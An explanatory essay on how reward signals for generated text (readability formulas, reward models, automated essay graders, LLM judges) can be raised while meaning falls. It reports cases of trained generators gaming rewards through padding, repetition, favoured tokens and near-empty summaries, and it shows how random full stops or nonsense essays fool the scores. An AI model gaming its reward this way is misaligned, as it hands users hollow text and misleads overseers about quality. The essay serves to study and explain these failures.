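# Surface fluency versus comprehension as reward signals for generated text

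## What is measured when a generated text is rewarded for reading well?

Developers of text generators, mainly large language models, steer what those programs write by scoring their output. The score can come from a person, a second language model, or a formula that counts words and full stops. Developers use it to choose which texts to show, which to train on, or which to make the generator more likely to produce.

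Developers often want the reward to measure how well a text reads, which can mean several things: the text is grammatical and smooth, its intended audience can follow it, readers feel that they have followed it, or readers have learned what it says. These usually go together in good human writing, but rewarding only one of them can produce text that lacks the others, because training raises whatever the score measures and leaves the rest to chance.

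### How a score changes a generator

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward. The generator being trained is the *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and the number an output receives is its *reward*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces both terms with a thermostat that switches a heater on or off and gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. That reward nearly matches the goal, since the owner wants a warm room. A language model's "action" is a whole text, which usually receives a single reward, and nothing in the surroundings supplies that reward. Developers have to build a scoring procedure that produces a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for the quality they want.

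*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys scores that need no human-written text for comparison, and describes three uses for them beyond ranking systems. The mildest is reranking, which leaves the generator itself unchanged. In *best-of-n selection*, the generator writes n outputs for the same prompt (the instruction it receives), and the system returns only the highest-scoring one.

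In filtering, developers score many texts, keep the best, and train the generator to imitate them. The texts may come from the web or from the generator itself, in which case Lambert reports that successful runs have sampled 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. Picking the best scores overall tilts the training data towards prompts that attract high scores. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four outputs each. Taking the top five outputs overall, instead of the best one for each prompt, keeps two texts for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best score was only 0.6. As a check, he suggests training another copy on outputs picked at random. If the copy trained on high scorers does no better, either the score or the sampled outputs were not useful for training.

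Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, then draws fresh outputs from the adjusted policy and repeats. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematics problems, introduced the version that matters most here, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, and a scorer gives each one a reward. GRPO then works out how far each output stands above or below its group:

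advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a hypothetical case, the prompt asks for a one-sentence warning on the door of a shed containing a petrol generator. The policy writes four outputs, and a scorer rates each one out of ten based only on its polish.

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Generator inside shed make gas no smell, you die, put outside." | 2 | −3 | −1.34 |
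| "Don't run generator in here, gas will kill." | 4 | −1 | −0.45 |
| "Never run the generator in this shed: the fumes can kill you." | 6 | +1 | +0.45 |
| "Safety is a shared journey that begins with thoughtful, informed choices." | 8 | +3 | +1.34 |

The mean is 5. The squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. Dividing each difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the last column. The update then makes the words in outputs with positive advantages more likely and the words in the others less likely, and limits how far one batch can change any probability.

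GRPO computes one advantage for the whole output, and *FIPO* (2026) points out that every token (a word or piece of a word) therefore gets the same credit, whatever it contributed. In the clumsy warning, "gas no smell" and "put outside" lose probability at the same rate as the bad grammar around them. Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would have been exactly the same if the four rewards had been 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3. When a group of outputs are equally informative and differ only slightly in polish, that slight difference determines the whole update.

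After a few hundred steps of this, the average reward rises, and the text about the shed door ends up with a sentence about journeys. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without achieving what the developers wanted it to measure. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the term as one of several names, including Goodhart's law, for cases where optimising against a proxy makes true performance worse. Nothing in the algorithm prevents this. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that current methods rely fully on the reward signal, and notes that about 20% of the annotations are wrong even in a carefully annotated collection of mathematics solutions.

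In the same paper, after training with groups of 64 outputs, the model's most frequent answer was right more often, but the share of problems with at least one right answer among its samples did not rise. The paper tentatively concludes that training made the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, and added little new ability. The finding comes from one seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics. If it carries over to prose, the generator can already write both the plain warning and the platitude before training, and the reward determines which of them people see.

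### The KL penalty

To limit the damage, developers usually tie the policy to its starting point. They deduct a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In Lambert's account the training then maximises

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the model it began as. The starting model already writes ordinary, mostly sensible language, and a policy that stays near it has less room to find odd texts that happen to score well.

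*DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty for each token as q − ln q − 1, where q is the starting model's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. A token whose probability has not changed incurs no penalty. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, q is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. The paper's β of 0.04 scales this to a deduction of about 0.008, which is small beside an advantage of 1.34. The penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the starting model, so a shift from platitudes to clear warnings can incur exactly the same penalty as a shift the other way.

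Best-of-n selection also shifts the distribution of published texts, even though it leaves the generator unchanged. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the KL distance of this shift as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four samples and only 3.17 for 64. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL distance than best-of-n, and that without a penalty the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The paper therefore calls KL distance an inadequate measure of how much optimisation has taken place.

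Some developers leave the penalty out. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it for simplicity and to save memory. But *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without a penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks where reward came rarely and only at the end, and its errors increased as training went on. The penalty in that paper measured distance from the policy that had just produced the batch, not from a separate starting model, so the result is more about training stability than reward hacking.

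### The price of a reader

A modest training run might take 400 steps with 256 texts at each step, say 64 prompts with four outputs each, which makes 102,400 texts to score. If a person spent two minutes reading each text and answering a question about it, the scoring would take about 3,400 hours, or 85 weeks of full-time work for one reader. The developers couldn't have this work done in advance, because the model generates the texts for each step only after the previous step's texts have been scored. A panel of readers would have to score the texts in 400 rounds, and start again whenever the developers changed a setting.

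The best-known readability formulas use words per sentence and syllables per word, which a program can count in a fraction of a second. In their survey, Ito and colleagues write that researchers widely regard human evaluation as more convincing than automatic scores, but often use the scores because human evaluation tends to be costly. They also warn that readability formulas can give misleading results.

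A middle way, which made reinforcement learning from human feedback practical, is to have people compare pairs of outputs once and train a *reward model* on those comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. The reward model then does the scoring. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, Lambert gives figures of 33,000 prompts for training the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning after it. This method produces many scores from a limited amount of human work. But the score is two steps removed from the reader's understanding, because it predicts a preference, and people can prefer a text for reasons that have little to do with what they learned from it.

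### Four meanings of "reads well"

*Fluency* is how grammatical, natural and smooth a text is, regardless of what it says. In the classic example, *Syntactic Structures* (Chomsky, 1957) compares "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Chomsky observed that both are nonsense, but any English speaker will recognise that only the first is grammatical. Speakers read it aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence, and read the reversed version like a list of unrelated words. Writers have since invented contexts that give the sentence a meaning, but on its own it gives a reader no usable information.

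In 2000 Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text and found that it made the grammatical order of Chomsky's two strings about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Chomsky had thought that no statistical model could separate them, because neither had ever occurred in English. Researchers now often use the probability that a language model assigns to a text to score its fluency and, according to Ito and colleagues, its coherence and readability as well. Going from fluency to readability is a large leap, because such a score can rank Chomsky's two strings correctly and by a wide margin even though a reader learns nothing from either.

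The clumsy warning in the table has the opposite profile. "Generator inside shed make gas no smell, you die, put outside" breaks several rules of grammar, but almost any adult who reads English would know what to do after reading it. It has high *comprehensibility*, meaning that a given class of readers could understand it easily. Comprehensibility depends on which readers are chosen. "Every compact Hausdorff space is normal" is fluent, short and made mostly of short words, but a reader who has never studied topology won't understand it. A comprehensibility measure is always an estimate, either computed from the text or collected from raters.

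*Felt understanding* is a reader's own report of having understood. It can be wrong, and people may not notice when meaning is missing altogether. In *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016), thirty participants each had a live conversation with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. At least eight minutes in, while the participant was silent, the partner clearly said Chomsky's sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." A minute later an experimenter interrupted. Participants then read in a questionnaire that some of them had heard a nonsensical sentence, and answered whether they had. Twenty said they had not, with a mean confidence of 8.8 out of 10. Of the ten who thought they had, only one could pick it out of a list with 20 other nonsense sentences.

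Roberts and colleagues interpret this last result as forgetting. Some of the ten may have guessed, since in the team's earlier messaging experiment 6 of the 20 people whose chats nobody had disturbed said that someone had. Conversation is also a poor match for reading, because politeness gives people a reason to let an odd remark pass. And the confidence ratings were about whether nonsense had occurred, not whether the listener had understood. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to be wary of rewarding text based on whether people say everything made sense.

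*Immediate understanding* is what a particular reader can show they have grasped directly after reading, for instance by answering questions. It differs from comprehensibility, which concerns what a class of readers could do with a text. A tired reader can miss the point of a clear warning. Someone who already knows about exhaust fumes can answer correctly without reading the warning, which is one of several difficulties in measuring understanding. A newcomer could learn where the generator may run from three of the four texts in the table, but not from the fourth, which earned the highest reward.

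The polish score in that example measures fluency, and the example was designed to make this obvious. It is harder to tell what a real reward measures. Readability formulas are said to measure comprehensibility, and reward models are said to measure human preference, but neither label is enough to predict what training against the score will produce. For any reward, we therefore have to ask which of the four qualities it measures and what happens to the other three when training raises the reward.

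## Why can length, punctuation and vocabulary scores rise while meaning falls?

In human writing, features that a program can count often correlate with quality. People who have more to explain usually write more, people who have worked out how their ideas fit together tend to punctuate correctly, and people who know a subject use its vocabulary, which often includes long words. Counting these features gives a fair idea of the meaning because the writer's competence produces both, but a text generator can produce the features without the meaning.

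An invented reward shows what happens then. It adds three counts, each with a maximum of 1:

R = min(words / 100, 1) + min(punctuation marks per 100 words / 15, 1) + min(mean letters per word / 6, 1)

A developer could defend every term. Short answers often leave things out, unpunctuated text is hard to follow, and precise words tend to be long. Here is another warning for the shed with the petrol generator:

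> The generator should never run inside this shed, because its exhaust contains carbon monoxide, an odourless gas that can kill within minutes. It should be outside, at least six metres from any door or open window.

It has 40 words, four punctuation marks (ten per 100 words) and 180 letters (4.5 per word), so it scores 0.40 + 0.67 + 0.75 = 1.82. If the words are shuffled and the punctuation stays in place, it might begin "Six kill any monoxide the open its," but it would still score 1.82, because none of the three counts depends on word order.

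Now take a sentence that tells the reader nothing:

> Genuine safety is a shared journey, a continuing commitment to thoughtful choices, careful preparation and lasting confidence in every season.

This has 20 words, three punctuation marks and 120 letters. Five copies in a row make a 100-word passage with 15 marks and an average of six letters per word, which scores the maximum of 3.00.

If these three texts formed a GRPO group, the warning and its shuffled version would each have an advantage of −0.71, and the empty passage would have +1.41. The update would penalize the clear warning as much as the shuffled one. A KL penalty would discourage the shuffled version far more than the empty passage. A clear 100-word passage could also score 3.00, but everything useful in this warning fits into 40 words. The other 60 would probably be padding, so even a generator that kept all the facts would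 make the warning worse by optimizing for the reward.

The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* credits the modern formulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and many of the ideas behind it to Donald Campbell (1969) and to Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on British monetary policy. The paper also gives an example that fits the invented reward. If informative answers are usually both longer and better, length predicts quality, but selecting for length gives longer answers without making them more informative.

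### The Flesch–Kincaid grade

The Flesch–Kincaid grade level estimates the US school grade that a reader needs in order to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A lower grade means an easier text. The formula penalises the long words that the invented reward favours, which may make it look like a safer guide to clarity. Consider this sentence of 24 words and 36 syllables:

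> Because carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, people who run a generator indoors can pass out before they know something is wrong.

Its grade is 0.39 × 24 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 11.47, near the end of secondary school. Now insert two full stops:

> Because carbon monoxide has. No colour or smell, people who run a generator indoors can pass. Out before they know that something is wrong.

The same words now make three sentences averaging eight words each, and the grade falls to 5.23. The grade would be the same if the two full stops came after any other two words inside the original sentence.

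The formula has this weakness even though it began as a way to predict how well people would do on comprehension tests. *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) traces it to Rudolf Flesch's 1943 doctoral dissertation. Flesch used 376 reading passages with eight comprehension questions each, and fitted a formula to predict the school grade of children who answered at least 75% of a passage's questions correctly. The present version dates from 1975, when Kincaid and colleagues tested 531 members of the US Navy on 18 passages from training manuals. But people had written all these passages, mostly without errors, so a full stop marked the end of a complete thought. Nobody had fitted the formula to text in which full stops fall at random.

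Tanprasert and Kauchak took the output of five systems that rewrite news articles in simpler language, and edited it in six crude ways. They applied each edit to between 10% and 100% of the sentences, and averaged the results over 100 random repetitions. Besides the Flesch–Kincaid grade they computed two scores that compare the output with a simplification written by a person. BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the human version, and SARI scores which words and phrases the system added, kept and deleted. These are some of the results for a system called Dress-Ls, with the edit applied to every sentence:

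| Edit | Flesch–Kincaid grade (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) | SARI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Insert a full stop at random | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Insert "the" at random | 5.19 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Insert a full stop and replace the longest word | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

Inserting "the" barely improves the score, because the extra word lowers the average syllable count but makes the sentence longer. Replacing the longest word improves it more, although that word often carries much of the sentence's meaning. The combined edit gave a system called Hybrid a grade just below zero.

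A much smaller edit was enough to change a ranking. Dress-Ls originally had the best BLEU and SARI scores, but Hybrid had a better (lower) grade, 4.78. Adding a random full stop to only 10% of Dress-Ls's sentences lowered its grade to 4.54, which put it first on all three scores, and reduced its BLEU by just 0.004. SARI hardly changed under any edit, partly because "the" is so common that an inserted one often matches a word in the human version, which offsets some of the damage to longer phrases.

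Tanprasert and Kauchak edited finished text rather than training a system against the formula, but they point out that a system that tends to split sentences would get the same benefit without anyone intending it. They recommend that researchers use sentence length and the formula's other components to describe what a system does, and stop treating the grade as a measure of success.

Developers of benchmarks still combine such formulas into quality scores. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, test how far language models' answers change when users add distracting remarks or personal details. They also track a score called "readability", the average of three numbers:

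- 1 − words / 1000, with a minimum of 0;
- the Flesch Reading Ease score divided by 100, and held between 0 and 1;
- 1 − Flesch–Kincaid grade / 12, with a minimum of 0.

Reading Ease is an older formula that uses the same two ratios: 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words). Averaging it with the Flesch–Kincaid grade therefore adds almost no protection. The intact sentence about carbon monoxide gets a readability of 0.53, while the broken one gets 0.75. The paper describes the scale as running from 0 to 1, but readability, the third number, has no upper limit. The one-word reply "No." has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of −3.4 and a readability of 1.09, whatever the question was.

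Kondrup and colleagues use the score to monitor answers, not to train models, and they describe it as a measure of surface form. They found that accuracy rose with readability on two mathematics benchmarks and fell with it on a health benchmark and a safety benchmark. They do not settle on a cause. On the health benchmark, longer answers may have covered more of the points on the grading rubric, in which case the trend would mostly reflect length, not how easily a patient could follow the advice.

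### Reward models can learn the wrong feature

A reward model trained on human judgements instead of a formula can have the same problem, because it may still learn to reward a countable feature. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three causes: people mislabel a group of examples, an irrelevant feature happens to correlate with good labels, or the examples leave out some kinds of text.

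They first demonstrated each cause with Sudoku, because a program can check exactly whether a finished grid is valid. They flattened the grid into a sequence of 81 numbers, gave a small generator between 36 and 80 of them, and had it write the rest. A reward model estimated the probability that the result was valid, and reinforcement learning trained the generator to raise that estimate.

| Fault in the reward model's training data | Accuracy on test examples like the training data | Average reward while training the generator | Grids that were actually valid |
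|---|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids among a million examples carry the label "valid", and only these end in 7 | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Almost every invalid grid repeats a number in its last nine cells | 99.9% | 0.96 (first 1,500 steps) | 7% |
| Every example ends in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

In the first experiment, mislabelled grids made up 0.05% of the data. The reward model still classified all of 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 as valid, and after training about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of correct completions. A generator that imitated the examples labelled valid, errors included, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The mislabelled examples did serious harm only when the generator was trained to maximise its score. A developer who looked only at the 99.3% result would have had no warning, because the test grids were drawn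 in the same way as the training data.

In one of their experiments with real language, Pang and colleagues trained a reward model on translations from Chinese into English in which experts had marked the errors. The model predicted, word by word, whether a piece of text was free of errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") as error-free, perhaps because there are few ways to get an ellipsis wrong. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters, which made the translations worse. The translator's BLEU score had been 23.1 before this training and never got above 21.0 during it, even with a KL penalty in force throughout.

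In another run, the model overused the word "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the words and word pieces in the data and was error-free about 95% of the time. A source sentence reporting that 66 countries had found evidence of mosquitoes transmitting Zika became a claim that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In a third run, the model overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would only lead the model to overuse others, which might be harder to spot.

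Gaps in reward models' training data have produced both very short and very repetitive text. One reward model rated summaries of multiple news articles for faithfulness. Its training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, and after a summarizer was trained against it, more than 90% of the summaries had two tokens or fewer. A summary that short can hardly contradict the articles, but it also can't convey what they are about.

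Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model using BLEURT, a score trained on human quality ratings, as the reward. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, with more than 40% of their three-word sequences repeating earlier ones in the same text. On long passages, BLEURT scores averaged 42.7 for highly repetitive translations and 42.3 for less repetitive ones. As the translation model trained, its BLEURT scores and repetition both rose, even with a strong KL penalty.

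These experiments used small, specialised models, and Pang and colleagues chose settings that would bring out the problem. They claim that it can happen, not that it always will. Larger models trained more recently show similar behaviour, however:

- *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to describe emotions, with a reward that counted matches against a reference list of emotion words. Extra words raised the chance of a match and synonyms cost nothing, so the descriptions filled up with emotion words until the developers added a length penalty.
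- *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) rewarded very long texts for their length and style, among other things. The model sometimes met the length requirement by repeating passages with slight changes, which got past the penalties for overlapping sentences and phrases.
- *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training a four-billion-parameter model on stories scored against a rubric raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58.
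- *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) added penalties during training as faults appeared in the texts. By step 10 its list for creative writing included dramatic-sounding dialogue whose lines contradicted one another or went round in circles.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers one reason reward models so often favor length. A reward model has to compress everything people like about a text into one number, and that number can represent a correlation between length and quality more easily than a subtler quality such as conciseness. Training then amplifies whichever feature is easiest to increase.

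### How far a proxy can be pushed

A flawed proxy can still be useful for a while, and in 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how long. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with six billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and treated its "gold" score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models were trained on those labels. The researchers then selected or trained for a high proxy score and tracked the gold score.

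The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n selection, a simple curve fitted the average gold score:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β. Beyond d = α/β the selected answers are worse than answers picked without any selection. (A caption in the paper labels the maximum score α/2β, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

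With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL distance of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. The gain falls slowly at first, to 0.95 for the best of 1,000, and would reach zero at around 24 million answers. The researchers chose this form after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, R = d(α − β ln d), which peaks where ln d = α/β − 1.

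The paper links the two constants to different versions of Goodhart's law. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus random noise. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for lucky noise, and if quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any rise in the proxy score is real. This reduces α, but true quality still goes up. Quality can fall only if the relation between feature and quality fails to hold outside the reward model's training data. The paper again uses length as its example, since longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop improving beyond the lengths that occur there. It attributes β mostly to this kind of failure. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

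In one of its examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy model had 12 million parameters. Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about a tornado as a swirling cloud of swirling air, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. That sentence is grammatical and much longer, but it doesn't answer the riddle. Out of 30,000, the top choice was a sentence about potholes letting water through and damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. So the gold model, whose scores were treated as the truth, also ranked a longer, worse answer above the right one. The paper acknowledges that its experiments leave out any gap between the gold labels and what people actually want.

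It also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given KL distance. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although the paper warns that this could depend on its settings. If this holds more generally, a penalty can keep a policy from going far past the peak gold score but can't raise that peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's output. The 2022 reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length is only one of the features involved. *RePO* (2025) replaced KL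 distance with the average gap that the policy had learned to put between preferred and rejected outputs, and the curve still fitted.

The 2022 paper had no clean rule for how the result depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of true quality with standard deviation σ, and prove that

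gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL distance, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The K term explains the early rise in the 2022 curves. The best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average, and the KL distance of best-of-n selection is roughly ln n − 1. The M term sets a ceiling because a finite number of comparisons provides limited information about which answers are good. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the bound reaches this ceiling at a KL distance of 7.6, or about the best of 5,400 answers. Selecting from more answers can't raise the bound, and it gives the proxy's errors more chances to determine which answer is selected.

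To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. ln M alone explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than its square root when the labels were noisy, so the exact form is less certain than the general point that returns to data diminish steeply. Moving from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √(ln M) by only 1.4. They haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy. As in 2022, another reward model's scores determined which answers counted as good.

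## Can an automated grader give high marks to a text that means nothing?

Testing companies scored writing by its countable features decades before anyone trained a language model on such scores. Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, called a countable proxy a *prox* and the quality it stood for a *trin*. For example, the share of words missing from a list of common ones is a prox for apt choice of words. Les Perelman, who ran university writing programmes for thirty years, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that most commercial graders still add up weighted proxies, roughly as Page's did. He set out to show that an essay could contain all the right proxies without meaning anything.

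### What e-rater counts

The grader he studied most closely was e-rater, owned by Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes it from ETS's side. The 2014 version used nine features. Four concern mistakes in grammar, usage, mechanics, and prepositions or set phrases. The other five are organization, development, sentence variety, word rarity and word length. E-rater multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. ETS uses linear regression to choose the weights that best reproduce the marks human readers gave a large collection of student essays.

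According to Perelman, e-rater computes "organization" and "development" from the number of paragraph-like units in the essay and their average length, though both terms sound like judgements about an argument. He compares this to judging how well read people are by their bookshelves, which interior decorators can fill by the foot.

Cahill and colleagues recount that in 2001 Powers and colleagues invited experts to write essays that e-rater would mark too high or too low. The experts found it easier to get marks that were too high, and repeating the same paragraphs over and over was enough to get them.

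### The BABEL essays

Defenders of automated scoring replied that expert writers could fool the graders but students could not. Perelman recalls in *BABEL Generator* that he decided to test this claim with something less intelligent than any student. In 2014, he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in four weeks. Given one to three keywords, the program produces an essay of random sentences full of long, rare words, some of them loosely related to the keywords. E-rater gave its highest mark, a 6, to a BABEL essay about theatre and money that contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

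Perelman submitted the essays to a paid practice site for the GRE that returned e-rater's marks. His published list covers 38 marked essays and gives the length of each, which makes it possible to sort them:

| Length in words | Essays | Marked 4 | Marked 5 | Marked 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–946 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

All 38 essays were equally meaningless, so differences in meaning can't explain the pattern. To make the longer essays, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random, which would make a real argument incoherent. The only essay that scored 0 was 1,071 words long, and e-rater flagged it as too long to score accurately. Perelman contrasts these results with a report by Mark Shermis, a strong advocate of automated scoring, who ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several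 early graders and got only 2s and 3s.

The practice site also sent Perelman comments, including one that his gibberish "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". Three other graders gave BABEL essays high marks. Curmudgucation (2014), an education blog, reports that one of them, My Access, scored an essay on privacy at 5.4 out of 6, with strong marks for "focus and meaning". The essay included the line "Humankind will always subjugate privateness."

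None of this would have earned a 6 on the real GRE, where a trained person also marked every essay. If that mark disagreed with e-rater's, a second person marked the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human marks. But a text generator trained with e-rater as its only reward would have no human marker, so it could get top marks for 990 words of nonsense like BABEL's.

### ETS builds a detector

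Cahill and colleagues generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 prompts from five high-stakes writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none with a warning. A 2016 version, which had new features for overall grammaticality, discourse coherence and use of sources, gave many of the essays a 3 on three of the tasks. On the task in which test takers compare two sources, the marks did not change, and Perelman describes them as almost entirely 5s.

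The team then trained a classifier to separate BABEL essays from student essays with similar e-rater marks. The classifier used only e-rater's own features and made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held back for testing.

The same features can earn nonsense a high mark and also expose it. A regression uses only the value of each feature, regardless of whether anyone writes that way. Suppose student essays run from 0 to 10 on a scale of word rarity, and each point goes with an extra 0.3 of a human mark. A BABEL essay at 15 then gains 1.5 marks over a student essay at 10, because the regression applies the same rate beyond the range of real essays. To detect the BABEL essay, the classifier needs to learn only that no student writes at 15. In the real data, the word rarity of BABEL essays and student essays had essentially no overlap on any of the five tasks.

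The new feature for discourse coherence did much worse. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), its separation of the two groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.88, depending on the task. Incoherence is the first thing a person notices about a BABEL essay, but the feature relies on transition phrases and chains of related words, and BABEL essays contain plenty of transitions.

To check for false alarms, Cahill and colleagues ran the classifier on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 90 by their breakdown, though their summary gives 76, the figure for one of the five tasks. Human readers had found 58 of the 90 unscorable and had given 31 of the others a mark of 1. One flagged essay, full of misspellings, says a flatworm has no "characteristic predators", apparently meaning natural predators.

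BABEL wrote the nonsense in both the training and the test data, so, as in the Sudoku experiments, a perfect or near-perfect test result is weak evidence of performance on other kinds of nonsense. The team knew this and tried a more general measure, which they call lexical-semantic cohesion. It represents each word as a list of numbers derived from the words that appear near it in news text, then averages the similarity between every pair of content words in the essay. BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096 on the five tasks, and student essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The two groups barely overlapped on four tasks but overlapped considerably on the comparison of sources. Averaging over all pairs also ignores word order, so shuffling the words in a student's essay would not change its score.

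Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can memorise rare words and learn to pad their paragraphs, and he thinks e-rater will almost certainly miss that. Cahill and colleagues agree that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text are harder to identify, but they doubt that such essays score so highly. They cite a 2014 experiment by Bejar and colleagues, who replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the marks stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

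In real GRE exams, e-rater marked essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might partly explain the gap, because students there memorise long, well-formed passages. A person may notice that such a passage doesn't quite fit the question, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but fluent text that people write without answering the question is a more believable exploit than BABEL.

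### Literary nonsense and GPT-5

E-rater cannot detect that a claim is meaningless, such as the claim that gravity can transmit pendulums. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare texts, should do better because it processes the words in order and has learned a great deal about which words belong together. Christoph Heilig, a theologian at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that OpenAI's models often did not, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP story in The Star from March 2026.

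Heilig asked models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate short texts out of ten for literary quality. He began with a plain one: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The models gave a high rating to an extreme version, "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." They consistently rated nonsense above plainer text, even with their reasoning features switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's evaluation of the argument.

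AFP says that he repeated the tests many times, but gives neither the number of runs nor the scores, so the plain text and the nonsense could have scored one point apart or six. The work had not yet been peer reviewed. AFP also mentions no human ratings, which matter here because some readers might also give the plain text, three flat sentences about a man in the rain, a 3 and the nonsense a 5 for the apparent effort. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who took no part in the work, told AFP it was not clear to him that humans are so different.

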